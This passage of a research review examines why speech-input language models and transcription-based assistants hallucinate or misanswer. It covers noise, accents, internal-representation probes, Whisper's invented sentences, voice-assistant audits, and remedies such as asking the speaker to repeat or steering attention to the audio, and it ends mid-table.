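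The two noise results can both be right, since Billa tested different speech-input models on different tasks. Together they rule out a general claim that transcribing first makes a system more robust. Choi and colleagues tested only one model family and trained each system once, so their result may not hold for other speech-input models.

### Information lost in Korean transcripts

Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, synthesized 1,500 Korean questions and added noise at levels from 20 dB down to −10 dB. Whisper transcribed each question, and a text model answered it using a written passage. The passage stayed intact, so noise could affect only the question.

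Whisper got 3% of the characters wrong in clean audio, 11% at 0 dB and 50% at −10 dB. Jung and Choi scored the answers by F1, which measures overlap with the reference answers. Four text models scored between 66% and 87% on the typed questions. With Whisper's transcripts, each kept 93% to 94% of its typed score at 0 dB and 63% to 71% at −10 dB. The larger models scored higher on the typed questions but were hardly better at compensating for transcription errors, which supports Jung and Choi's conclusion that most of the loss comes from information missing in the transcript.

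Telling the text models that the question might contain recognition errors, and asking them to infer the original intent, didn't help. The two largest models changed by less than a point, and the two smaller ones did worse. One would expect this if the missing words could not be inferred from the rest of the question.

A small error can badly damage a Korean transcript because many word parts are single syllables, each written as one character. In one example, a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty became one about the calendar of the first dynasty. Jung and Choi found 1,206 cases in which exactly one character was wrong. Qwen2.5-7B's average F1 on these was 64.7%, compared with 81.9% on the full set of typed questions.

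That difference probably overstates the effect of a single character. The questions that Whisper got slightly wrong may also have been harder to answer, and the comparison doesn't use the scores for typed versions of those same questions. Errors in grammatical particles, which should usually do less harm, gave an F1 of 67.7%, only 3 points higher than errors in content words. If changed meanings explained most of the loss, the gap would probably be wider.

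Jung and Choi also compared Qwen2.5-7B, answering from Whisper transcripts, with Qwen2.5-Omni, which uses a version of the same language model. Qwen2.5-Omni did better at every noise level, with an F1 of 85.0% against 81.3% in clean audio and 63.0% against 51.8% at −10 dB, the loudest noise. Its score on clean speech also exceeded the 81.9% that Qwen2.5-7B reached with typed questions, so the additional multimodal training must have changed the language model or the way it answers. The 3.7-point lead in clean audio may therefore have little to do with direct access to the sound. The increase in the lead to 11.2 points at −10 dB is better evidence that this access helps.

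The differences are in the same direction but smaller for a newer model, Qwen3-Omni. In *From Text to Voice* (2026), which tests models on requests to use software tools, Qwen3-Omni scored 62.2 with typed requests, 60.4 with synthesized speech and 58.9 with transcripts of that speech.

### Reading words out of the hidden layers

The logit lens is a way to examine a model's processing before it produces an answer. A backbone passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which updates a vector at every position, and normally only the last layer's output is used directly to choose a word. The logit lens instead takes the vector from a middle layer, multiplies it by the matrix that normally produces the word scores, and lists the highest-scoring words. If those words match the speech at the positions that hold sound, the backbone has built something like a transcript.

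Billa applied the lens to 1,000 recordings. In Ultravox, about 1% of the decoded tokens appeared in the true transcript at layer 16, 15% at layer 24 and 34% at layer 31. The decoded text was often recognizable, such as "the House of Commons in July" where the speaker had said "House of Commons on April 27th 1992". In Qwen2-Audio, the share peaked at 23%, and the decoded text included fragments in several languages.

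A language model's late layers prepare to predict the next word, so what the lens displays at a position may mix what the speaker said with a guess about what comes next. In the wrong date, "July" could be a word the model misheard or a plausible continuation, and the lens does not cleanly separate the two.

To test whether this decoded text could support the model's answers, Billa gave it to a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B as if it were a transcript. On news topics, the copy's answers matched Ultravox's almost perfectly (kappa 0.94). A few words such as "football" or "stocks" are enough to identify a topic. On sentiment, kappa was 0.14 and the copy's accuracy was 51%, about chance, while Ultravox scored 84%. On commonsense questions, the copy scored 33% and Ultravox 67%. Ultravox evidently has access to much more of the question than the lens can decode.

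### Removing the text information

Finding words in a model's vectors doesn't prove that the model uses them. A causal test has to change the vectors and check whether the answer changes. Billa used LEACE, a method that finds the directions in which a simple linear classifier could read off some property, and removes them:

h′ = h − Ph

Here h is the original vector and Ph is the part that the method removes. Afterwards no linear classifier can recover the property from h′, though a nonlinear one might. Billa applied the method to nine layers at once so that the model could not restore the information from an untouched layer. The table gives Ultravox's accuracy.

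| What Billa removed | News topics | Sentiment | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.9% | 86.1% | 70.4% |
| 159 directions that predict the first word | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| 159 random directions | 78.9% | 84.6% | 58.6% |
| 49 directions that predict the sequence of characters | 9.0% | 63.8% | 44.9% |
| 2 directions that predict pitch and loudness | 70.0% | 70.4% | 50.8% |

Removing random directions did far less damage than removing the text-related ones, so the collapse isn't just a result of disturbing the model. Billa concludes that text information is necessary for the answers.

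However, a model that had lost the sentence but could still answer would guess the sentiment correctly about half the time, so to score zero, Ultravox must have stopped giving usable answers. Billa also applied the erasure while the model was generating its answer, which could have damaged its ability to produce any words, including the label. The result shows that the backbone can't work without these directions, but it doesn't show that the backbone uses an internal transcript of the question.

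Removing pitch and loudness lowered the score on commonsense questions by 20 points, although these questions should hardly depend on either. The drop is further evidence that the method damages more than its target. Billa notes that the synthesized voices may have contributed to it.

Erasing a property from every question can't explain why the model got a particular one wrong. A more informative experiment would replace the internal representation of one word, such as "toaster", with that of another, such as "snowboard". If the model then answered as though the user had asked about a snowboard, that would show that the representation affects which object the model answers about.

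### Similar representations, different answers

A model might represent a spoken question in almost the same way as the typed version and still answer the two differently. In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) looked for this in four open models. One of their two test sets was the 1,000 synthesized questions that Hsu and colleagues had also used in their study of puzzles about who tells the truth.

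They compared the vectors with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether words that lie close together in one representation also lie close together in the other. CKA is zero if the two arrangements are unrelated and one if they have the same shape. They also applied a version of the logit lens just before the model answers and calculated a margin at each layer, which is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong one.

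In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, speech and text became similar in the middle layers, but their margins separated in the late layers. Qwen2.5-Omni got 233 of the 1,000 questions right only when they were typed, and for these its average late-layer margin was 0.135 higher with text than with speech. For the 107 questions it got right only when they were spoken, the average margin was 0.230 higher with speech.

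This result is partly circular, because Hsu and colleagues grouped the questions by which version the model answered correctly, and the correct version would naturally end up with the larger margin. The analysis is still informative because it shows that the difference appears after the two representations have already become similar.

The similarity is less certain than the main result suggests. In a check that did not depend on pairing spoken sounds with written words, a spoken question was not consistently more similar to its own typed version than to other questions of the same type. The middle layers may share a general structure for speech and text without preserving every detail needed for the answer.

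In Qwen2-Audio, by contrast, the representations of speech and text remained dissimilar through the middle layers. At every layer, the model gave the correct answer to four-choice spoken knowledge questions a probability of 24% to 27%, about chance. It scored 43 points lower with speech than with text. A failure to turn speech into a usable form explains these results better than trouble choosing an answer later does.

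The most direct evidence about hearing comes from giving Qwen2.5-Omni transcripts of its spoken questions, which keeps the backbone the same. Its accuracy was 61.5% with speech, 71.5% with Whisper's transcripts and 74.1% with the original typed questions. The transcripts corrected 181 of the 233 answers that had been right with typed text but wrong with speech, so for most of these questions the recording contained the information the model needed.

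In a separate run with longer answers, the model answered 178 questions correctly only when they were typed, though a speech recognizer had transcribed 123 of them correctly. When the recordings were played 1.2 times as fast at the same pitch, the model answered 50 of those 123 correctly. Many of the answers must have been unstable, since faster speech contains no additional information. In the main run, speeding up the recordings corrected 151 answers across all 1,000 questions and made 129 correct answers wrong.

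Models do not always answer more accurately from transcripts than from speech. On the knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 70.2% with speech and 59.2% with transcripts. Hsu and colleagues caution that transcription can change the layout of a multiple-choice question as well as its words, so a lower score with transcripts does not necessarily mean that the transcriber got the words wrong.

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows what it heard in a recording. *PolySpeech-100* examined failures by four models, including Qwen2.5-Omni, that had reasoned step by step about recorded speech. It attributes over 85% of these failures to reasoning, because the models quoted the relevant speech accurately but drew a bad conclusion from it. In some cases, a model heard two facts correctly but hallucinated a causal link between them that the speaker never mentioned. The percentage comes from a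 qualitative reading of failures under one kind of prompt, so it may not hold for all errors on speech.

### When the words and the sound disagree

Another way to find out what a model relies on is to make two sources of information conflict. In *DEAF* (2026), Xiong, Qi and colleagues play models a clip of someone saying something happy in a sad voice, for example, and ask about the tone of voice. In other clips, the words conflict with the background sounds or with the speaker's apparent age and sex. Sometimes a written prompt adds a false description of the sound.

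The table gives the range of accuracy across seven models. The correct answer always follows the sound.

| Question about | Misleading words in the recording | Misleading written prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in the voice | 0.4–14.6% | 1.3–25.9% | 0–3.4% |
| Background sounds | 0.7–14.3% | 2.4–29.8% | 0–7.9% |
| Speaker's age or sex | 0.9–72.8% | 0–52.2% | 3.4–34.1% |

Guessing among the four emotions would be right 25% of the time, so the models were usually following the misleading text rather than answering at random. When both the words and the prompt were misleading, GPT-4o's audio version chose the emotion that the text suggested 99.7% of the time. The model was right 93.6% of the time when the prompt named the correct emotion, so refusals can't explain its low scores.

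People could identify the sounds in these clips, but some models might not have been able to. Banerjee and colleagues checked this before looking for a cause. In Qwen2-Audio, a linear classifier could identify the speaker's gender from the encoder's later layers with 100% accuracy, and that information still reached the backbone. Yet the model tended to follow a written claim that gave the wrong gender. Across three kinds of conflict, six models followed the text 78% of the time.

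In the middle layers of Qwen2-Audio, Banerjee and colleagues then blocked the direct connection from the false claim to the words being generated. This reduced the rate at which the model followed the claim from 100% to 38% in open answers. In multiple-choice questions, the rate was still 98%, apparently because the claim had already influenced how the model processed the question and options. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) likewise concludes, from experiments on the internal workings of models, that conflicting text suppresses information from the audio without removing it.

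These experiments show that a model can extract information from speech and still not use it in its answer. They are a poor guide to how often text overrides speech in ordinary questions, which usually come with no text that contradicts the speaker. In Billa's test with human recordings, four models answered 78% to 97% of the questions correctly from the audio alone. When Billa added a transcript with one important detail changed, and warned the models that the transcript might be wrong, they followed it 17% to 63% of the time. If one question in fifty came with such a contradiction, a model that followed the text 17% of the time would get about 0.3% of all questions wrong for that reason.

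The wording of the warning also had a large effect. Telling Gemini that the transcript was deliberately corrupted reduced the rate from 19% to 3.8%. Asking it to transcribe the recording first raised the rate to 33%, although a similar instruction helped with noisy questions when there was no misleading transcript. A conflict test therefore partly measures how much a model relies on a document under particular instructions.

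"Text" can also mean different things. When a model in *DEAF* labels a sad voice as happy because the speaker used happy words, it is relying on words it recovered from the recording. Its language-model prior may link happy words with a happy voice, but the model hasn't ignored the recording in favor of that prior. Since words and voice usually agree in everyday speech, this shortcut would work much more often there than in a test made up of exceptions.

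### Assigning a particular error

When a model wrongly answers "yes" to a spoken question about a snowboard that isn't there, the most useful comparison would give the same model the question as typed text, as a transcript of the recording, and as speech.

If the model also says "yes" to the typed question, mishearing isn't needed to explain the error. The error could come from the prior, poor vision, or a general tendency to say "yes". POPE's random and adversarial questions would help separate these causes. An error on a correct transcript counts as a language-model error in Billa's sense, but it isn't necessarily an error of expectation, as the disputed news topics show.

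If the answer is "no" to the typed question but "yes" to a transcript that reads "snowman", the transcribe-then-answer system's error comes from transcription. The speech-input model may have made the same mistake, especially if it also names a snowman when asked what the question was about.

The hardest case is when the model correctly answers "no" to both the typed question and the transcript, but "yes" to the speech. The recording was clear enough for a speech recognizer, but the model may still have misheard it. If the hidden layers yield "snowboard", the word actually spoken, mishearing is less likely, which would suggest that the model failed to use the word. If they yield "snowman", that would support mishearing, though the lens could also show a guess.

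In the study by Hsu and colleagues, 181 of the 233 answers that were right only in text (78%) fall into this last group. Some corrections could be luck, since each question had two possible answers. The study used synthesized voices without added noise, and its questions were about logic and language, not photographs. More noise should increase the share of errors in which the transcript is also wrong, but nobody seems to have run the three-way comparison on noisy questions about absent objects.

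## Evidence from systems in use

Comparing typed, transcribed and spoken versions of a question requires access to the model. Outside testers of a commercial voice assistant usually see only the request and the reply, so they have to judge the reply without knowing which words the assistant recognized.

### False news claims put to voice assistants

Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, tested ChatGPT Voice, Google's Gemini Live and Amazon's Alexa+ for NewsGuard, a company that keeps a database of false claims spreading online. They picked 20 claims about health, US politics, world news and foreign disinformation, and tested each assistant on every claim with three types of request. In the neutral request, they asked whether the claim was true. In the leading request, they treated the claim as true and asked how or why it had happened. In the malicious request, they asked for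 a script, such as a radio segment, that presented the claim as fact. The table shows how often each assistant repeated the claims.

| Request | ChatGPT Voice | Gemini Live | Alexa+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leading | 2 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Malicious | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| All | 13 of 60 | 14 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

NewsGuard's report gives conflicting figures for how often ChatGPT and Gemini repeated falsehoods in response to malicious requests. Its opening gives 45% for ChatGPT and 50% for Gemini, and a later paragraph gives the reverse. The totals show that the later paragraph is right. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods*, NewsGuard's chart has both assistants at 5% for neutral requests, with ChatGPT at 10% and Gemini at 20% for leading ones. With 20 requests of each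 type, those rates equal 3 falsehoods for ChatGPT and 5 for Gemini. Subtracting these from the totals of 13 and 14 leaves 10 falsehoods in response to malicious requests for ChatGPT, or 50%, and 9 for Gemini, or 45%.

Malicious requests account for 19 of the 27 false replies, and those 19 replies are poor evidence of hallucination. In one case, ChatGPT and Gemini both produced a radio-style segment claiming that children of Ukrainian oligarchs had died in a fire in the Swiss ski town of Crans-Montana. Both models had evidently interpreted the request correctly, and they may have been able to identify the claim as false. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) had already reported that testers could get OpenAI's voice model to repeat false information aloud, and called this a known issue for the company's text models.

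Gemini and ChatGPT each failed once on the neutral requests, which are the closest to ordinary questions. With only 20 questions, the 95% interval for that failure rate runs from almost zero to about 25%. On the leading requests, which test whether an assistant accepts a false premise, Gemini failed four times and ChatGPT twice. These counts are also too small to rank the two assistants.

Blachez and colleagues describe no typed version of the requests and no variation in voice, accent or noise, so the audit can't show whether speech made any of these errors more likely. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. It used a different set of 10 claims and mostly different products, so comparing the two audits doesn't show that talking is safer than typing.

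The perfect score for Alexa+ is also hard to interpret. An Amazon vice president credited the company's safeguards and its partnerships with news organizations, but NewsGuard notes that the three companies disclose too little to explain why their results differ. All 20 claims were false, so an assistant that rejected every surprising piece of news would have scored equally well.

### Invented sentences in recordings of real speakers

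Researchers can check a transcript against its recording, which makes invented text much easier to identify. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) used interviews from AphasiaBank, a research archive of speech by people with and without aphasia. Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain injury, often a stroke. The 437 speakers talked about their lives, retold fairy tales or described pictures. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of their English speech into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each.

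Researchers sent every audio segment in their study to OpenAI's Whisper service twice in April and May 2023. They expected Whisper to transcribe real words in much the same way each time, while invented words would change. For example, one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper's first transcript continued with text about softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and its second with text about sticks dipped in egg wash. A program selected segments whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and contained more text than the speaker had said, and people then reviewed those segments.

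The review confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Whisper had transcribed each segment twice, and 312 of the roughly 26,300 transcripts, or 1.2%, contained invented text. Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of the 312 as potentially harmful. Some added violence, some made up names, relationships or illnesses, and others sounded like a broadcaster or gave a website address. For example, Whisper wrote "Thank you for watching!" after "Cinderella danced with the prince and".

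The true rate was probably higher, because the method misses any fabrication that is the same both times. Repeated sampling, which Nesterenko and colleagues used on Qwen2-Audio's answers, had the same weakness.

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. Koenecke and colleagues suspected long pauses, since a program that detects voices found none in 41% of the average recording from people with aphasia, compared with 15% for the others. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an invention when the other factors stay the same. Its coefficient for the silent share of a recording is 0.951, so going from 15% to 41% silence multiplies the odds by

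e^(0.951 × 0.26) ≈ 1.28

That is a modest increase. Ten additional spoken words are associated with a larger increase, by a factor of e^(0.056 × 10) ≈ 1.75. Among people with aphasia, segments with invented text were 42.4% silent on average, compared with 40.6% for other segments, so pauses alone only weakly predict invented text.

A pause contains no evidence for any word, so what Whisper writes there must come largely from patterns it learned about how such a text continues. The recipe that followed "bread and butter" fits this explanation. Koenecke and colleagues link the phrases thanking viewers to YouTube, but their evidence is indirect. They cite reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe YouTube videos for training GPT-4, which do not establish that Whisper itself was trained on YouTube.

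Koenecke and colleagues suggest that non-native speakers might face the same problem if they hesitate more, but their data can't show whether this is true. In their regression, the odds of a hallucination for native English speakers could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 6 times the odds for non-native speakers.

### Later versions of Whisper

In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 segments through Whisper again, and only 12 still produced invented text. The way the segments were chosen can't explain a drop this large. Each had been selected for failing at least once, so some improvement was likely even with an unchanged system. But the segments had produced 312 bad transcripts over two runs, so 125 had failed both times, and an unchanged system should have failed again on roughly that many or more. The researchers attribute the improvement to an update the month before. They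 also reran 250 randomly chosen segments and found one new case of invented text, too few to estimate a new rate.

Speech recognizers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI produced no comparable inventions on the 187 segments. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. This comparison favors the competitors, because Whisper had failed on all of these segments and another recognizer might fail on different ones. The same caution applies to the results in *CrisperWhisper* (2024), which describes a version of Whisper retrained to transcribe every word and hesitation. On the recordings identified in *Careless Whisper*, the retrained model produced no harmful inventions but repeated text in loops on 10.

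*Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024), a small study, also found invented sentences, which appeared in four of its 16 transcripts of whole conversations. In an interview about the death of the speaker's mother, Whisper added a line about "my wife, whom I loved so much". Another transcript ended with a subtitle credit. The study found no pattern in when the inventions occurred and did not treat them as specific to Swiss German.

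Four in 16 sounds far worse than 1.2%, but the two figures use different units. If each sentence has a 1.2% chance of an invention, independently of the others, a conversation of 24 sentences already has a 25% chance of containing one:

1 − (1 − 0.012)²⁴ ≈ 0.25

Most recent tests of Whisper use audio with no speech. According to Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, an earlier study found that Whisper-large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of such recordings. The earlier study appears to be *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), which also listed the phrases Whisper most often invents. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured a rate of 86.9% for the same model on their own collection. Both rates could depend on the choice of clips and the use of Whisper's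 silence filter. Neither rate measures how often Whisper invents text when someone is speaking.

Hallucinations can also spread to other recognizers through training data. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper were trained on transcripts that Whisper generated.

### Requests that an assistant turned away

In *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026) studied a deployed German-language smartwatch assistant whose users are mostly between 60 and 90 years old. A Microsoft recognizer transcribes the speech, and a Google program matches the transcript to one of the watch's functions, such as calling someone or recording blood pressure. If the program's confidence is below a threshold, the watch triggers a fallback instead of carrying out a function. In many assistants, the fallback is a generic reply, such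 as a request to rephrase.

Fallbacks made up 6% to 7% of all requests. Schneider and colleagues collected 7,857 of them from six months of use, then removed duplicates, empty transcripts and replies given in the middle of a dialogue. They sorted the remaining 3,030 by what the person seemed to want.

| Type of input | Share of the 3,030 |
|---|---|
| Not meant for the assistant | 70.6% |
| Clear request that the watch could handle | 24.1% |
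| Clear request for something it could not do | 3.4% |
| Unclear or conflicting request | 1.9% |

Most of the fallbacks were therefore correct abstentions, because the watch had picked up conversations, radio or television, including the line from German medicine commercials about asking a doctor or pharmacist. The second group consists of over-refusals, which are requests the watch could have handled. If their share is similar among all fallbacks, the watch wrongly refused about 1.5% of all requests. Some of the requests in this group contained recognition errors, such as *Tasten* (buttons) for *Tassen* (cups) in a question about how much coffee the user had drunk.

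Schneider and colleagues also tested whether language models could determine from the transcript alone if someone was addressing the assistant. They told the models to choose "unintended" when unsure. The published precision and recall imply that Qwen 3.5 4B, a small open model, still classified about 49% of the unintended speech as a request. With worked examples in the prompt, the figure rose to 78%. A simple classifier made this error on about 9% of the unintended speech, and Gemma 4 with examples on 8%. Every system received the same text, so Qwen's extra errors can't come from mishearing. They show a strong tendency to classify speech as a request, at least in this small model.

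The logs contain only cases in which the program's confidence was low. If the recognizer mistook one valid command for another, the watch might have carried out the wrong command with high confidence, and the exchange would be missing from the logs. Schneider and colleagues consider such confident mistakes more harmful than an unnecessary request for clarification.

Readers can't tell from the collection what people said, even in the failures it contains. The researchers worked from transcripts without the earlier conversation, and they call their conclusions about users' intentions educated guesses. They give examples of failures caused by noise, recognition errors and unsupported requests, but don't report how many failures each cause produced. Separating a misheard request from an unusual one would require recordings or a follow-up question to the user.

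### What developers publish about accents and noise

Developers are better placed to measure these errors because they can use their own recordings and examine each stage of their systems. No 2026 system card from OpenAI or Google appears to report a voice model's accuracy or hallucination rate by accent or noise level.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), published in July, covers the models that replaced ChatGPT's earlier voice mode. OpenAI tested them on real users' recordings and synthesized prompts, but scored the replies for safety, not accuracy. Internal and external testers also tried altered audio, but the card doesn't report those results separately. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Realtime-2 lists only overall gains on two audio tests.

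Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) likewise gives overall scores on three tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), a card from August, is more specific about weaknesses. It says that the translation model can struggle to identify the language when the speaker has a non-native accent, that background noise may get through, and that the transcription models may hallucinate. The card itself gives no figures for these problems.

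For its 2024 GPT-4o system card, OpenAI tested the model's voice mode on four sets of knowledge and commonsense questions, using synthesized speech based on 27 voices from many countries. The model did "marginally but not significantly worse" with these voices than with three of OpenAI's standard voices. This is mildly reassuring about accents, but an average over 27 voices could hide a large drop in accuracy for one of them. The card also mentions anecdotal evidence that noise, echo and poor recordings weakened the model's safety behavior, but reports no measurement of their effect on factual answers.

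Amazon's 2025 report on its voice model Nova Sonic includes word error rates for questions in regional varieties of English and for noisy meetings. Amazon also says it evaluated fairness by age, gender and accent, but gives no results. The error rates don't measure how often Nova Sonic answered a misheard question instead of asking the speaker to repeat it. Outside tests of commercial models, such as the simulated shop calls by Ray and colleagues, remain more informative about accents and noise.

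## What attempted remedies show about the causes

A remedy that changes one stage of a system can also help locate the source of errors. If a model answers correctly once the speaker repeats a word, the first recording probably failed to convey that word. If the answer improves when the model gives the same recording more weight, the model had the evidence but underused it. This reasoning can fail because a remedy sometimes compensates for a fault at another stage.

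Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy to try, and the results are mixed. Asking the model for a transcript or for a list of the people in a puzzle raised accuracy, but allowing Qwen2-Audio to abstain led it to refuse most of the answerable questions in one test.

### Asking the speaker again

In *Proactive for Uncertainty*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to separate two kinds of error in a transcribe-then-answer system: words the recognizer missed because the audio was poor, and words it could not recognize even in clear audio. They used small detectors that read the recognizer's internal state, much like the probe that predicted Qwen2-Audio's hallucinations. They trained one detector on errors in clean recordings, which often involve rare names, jargon or accents, and another on words whose transcription changed when they distorted the same recording. A third detects speech that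 the recognizer skipped. When a detector flags something, GPT-5.2 asks the speaker to repeat it, perhaps in a quieter place, or to spell it, for up to three rounds.

The table shows word error rates before and after. For the correction without asking, GPT-5.2 saw only the recognizer's best candidate transcripts.

| Recordings | Original transcript | Corrected without asking | Corrected after asking |
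|---|---|---|---|
| Financial calls with added noise | 17.57% | 17.08% | 12.12% |
| Indian-accented English | 6.08% | 5.84% | 4.72% |
| Newspaper text, read clearly | 4.23% | 3.78% | 3.77% |

On the newspaper text, GPT-5.2 could repair as much from context as by asking to hear the words again. With noise or an accent, it could repair much less from context than by asking, which supports the view that mishearing caused those errors.

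The gains would probably be smaller with real speakers. A second copy of GPT-5.2 played the speaker and was given the intended sentence, and a synthesizer read its replies in one clear voice. On the noisy calls, the final error rate was lower than the recognizer's 13.61% on the clean collection those calls came from. The questions must therefore have done more than undo the noise, perhaps by replacing difficult speech with easy speech. When the synthesizer imitated the original Indian speakers, though it kept only part of their accent, the error rate fell only to 5.15%, so the clear voice had supplied about a third of the gain.

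Errors in accented speech were also hard to detect. On a test with eight accents, a measure of the recognizer's confidence caught 13% of the wrong or added words, while the trained detector caught 39% at the same rate of false flags. A system that asks for clarification only when its recognizer's confidence is low would therefore miss most of these errors. Sentences with errors that no detector flagged stayed almost unchanged. Misidentifying the type of distortion did less harm than missing an error, since noisy sentences still improved about 60% as much as when the type was identified correctly.

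Peng and colleagues also graded answers to 200 synthesized requests on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 85.6 with the exact text, 72.2 with transcripts of distorted audio, and 82.6 after the questions, so asking again recovered about three-quarters of the loss. The grades measure overall quality and don't show how many of the bad answers were hallucinations.

Asking the speaker to clarify can also fail when the speaker cooperates fully. One simulated speaker said "We were dunzo" and spelled out the last word, but the system settled on "Zoe". It may have misrecognized the letters, or the language model may have been biased toward a familiar name.

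PARDON, the system in *Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026), looks only for errors that a cleaner repetition would fix. A recognizer can confuse two words that sound alike however clearly someone says them, so asking the speaker to repeat them would waste time. The training data are conversations recorded simultaneously by a distant microphone and one worn by the speaker. The same recognizer transcribes both recordings, and the differences between the transcripts show which errors better sound would remove.

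For each word, PARDON estimates

expected errors fixed = e × [(1 − d) + d × ℓ]

Here e is the probability of a fixable error at a given word, d is the probability that such an error consists of missing words just before that word, and ℓ is the number of missing words. If e is 0.6, d is 0.5 and ℓ is 3, a repetition should fix 1.2 errors on average. When the expected number of corrections in a stretch of words is high enough to justify an interruption, PARDON quotes the words on either side and asks the speaker what they said there.

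In a design meeting, the speech recognizer transcribed a remark as "We have the number buttons, I guess." PARDON asked what came before "the number", and the reply was "Leave out", which reversed the meaning. The first transcript was fluent and plausible, so a text model would have had little sign of the error.

On the meetings, PARDON removed 23% of the word errors with synthesized replies and 16% with replies cut from the headset recordings. At dinner parties, it removed 18% and 13%. The interruptions and repeated words came to six or seven units per minute, counting each interruption as one unit and each repeated word as a twentieth of a unit. A language model that chose and combined words from five candidate transcripts, without asking speakers anything, removed only 6% of the errors on the meetings and 5% at dinner parties.

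Always picking the best of the five candidates would have removed 28% and 27% of the errors. So the candidates often included better wording, but the language model couldn't identify it without the sound. Peng and colleagues say correction without asking failed because the candidates didn't contain the right words. The PARDON results suggest this is only part of the explanation.

When a system asks a speaker to repeat part of a sentence, it can mishear the reply too. One speaker said "For I yeah the whistle", which the recognizer reduced to "The whistle". It transcribed the reply as "For hell yeah, the whistle", and the correction left the text unchanged. In another case, the transcript was already right, and asking the question introduced an error. The headset replies are also the original words from a closer microphone, not real repetitions. Someone who has to repeat part of a sentence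 several times a minute may rephrase it or give up. Parashar and colleagues measured only transcription, and they warn that people with less familiar accents may face more interruptions.

A voice agent can ask for confirmation of names and codes even when its confidence is high. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents in 213 simulated calls about flights, personnel matters and computer support. It counts going ahead without a required confirmation as a failure of accuracy, even if the agent reaches the right result. Because one wrong character can make a confirmation code useless, it separately checks whether transcribing systems got each name and code right.

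The test also penalizes agents that repeat earlier questions, so unnecessary checking lowers their scores. None of the 12 systems passed on both accuracy and quality of conversation in more than half of the calls. Accents and noise, which the test varies separately, lowered some average scores by as much as 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores are for whole systems, so we can't tell from them how many false answers confirmation prevents.

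### Making the model use the sound

Asking again supplies new evidence. Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026), in *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, instead gave more weight to evidence the model already had. Their method uses attention heads, the parts of each layer that control how much one position in the input draws on the others. Each head distributes a total weight of one over those positions. For each of Qwen2-Audio's 1,024 heads, the researchers measured the share of weight on the audio just before the model answered. They then picked the 20 heads whose share best predicted whether the answer would be right.

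A combined score from these heads was higher on questions where replacing the recording with silence changed the model's answer. The score therefore seems to track whether the model uses the sound, at least for multiple-choice questions.

The next step, called steering, runs the model once with the recording and once with silence of the same length. The difference between the two internal states is roughly what the sound contributed. Steering adds more of it to the final state h:

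h′ = h + β × Σ wₗ (hₗ with audio − hₗ with silence)

The sum covers the layers that contain the selected heads. The weight wₗ is the share of those heads in layer l, and β sets the strength.

Steering raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy from 49.2% to 57.3% on 1,000 questions from MMAU, the collection of speech, music and other sounds that Foo and colleagues also used. Steering based on randomly chosen heads added only about 2 points, so the choice of heads mattered. The method also raised the accuracy of R1-AQA, a related model with extra training on questions about audio, from 64.5% to 69.4%. It requires a second run for every question, and setting β too high lowers accuracy.

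Steering helped Qwen2-Audio most on speech, raising its accuracy from 42.0% to 56.1%, close to the 57.4% that R1-AQA reached without steering. Steering adds no sound, so the recordings must already have contained what the model needed for many of the extra correct answers. This supports the idea that models hallucinate partly because they underuse the evidence they have. But the questions were written, so the result doesn't show what steering does when a model mishears the question, and Glazer and colleagues tested neither noise nor accents. Steering amplifies whatever the model took from the sound, so it could even increase the influence of a misheard word.

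Contrastive decoding applies a similar idea to the model's predictions. It compares the score of each possible next token with and without the audio, and favors tokens that the audio made more likely. A common form is

new score = (1 + α) × score with audio − α × score without audio

Suppose "Yes" scores 2.0 and "No" scores 1.5 with the audio, and 2.5 and 1.0 without it. The model would normally answer "Yes", even though the audio moved it toward "No". With α set to 1, the new scores are 1.5 for "Yes" and 2.0 for "No".

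If expectations alone caused false answers, this subtraction should help a great deal. In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) reimplemented Audio-Aware Decoding, a contrastive method whose code was not public. They tested it and their own method, LIME, on yes/no questions about whether a recording contains a certain sound. LIME estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer, then temporarily adjusts the model's internal values to increase the audio's contribution. The table gives Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on three versions of the test, with F1 in parentheses.

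| Version | Ordinary | Contrastive | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.2% (26.8%) | 59.5% (31.6%) | 63.4% (50.3%) |
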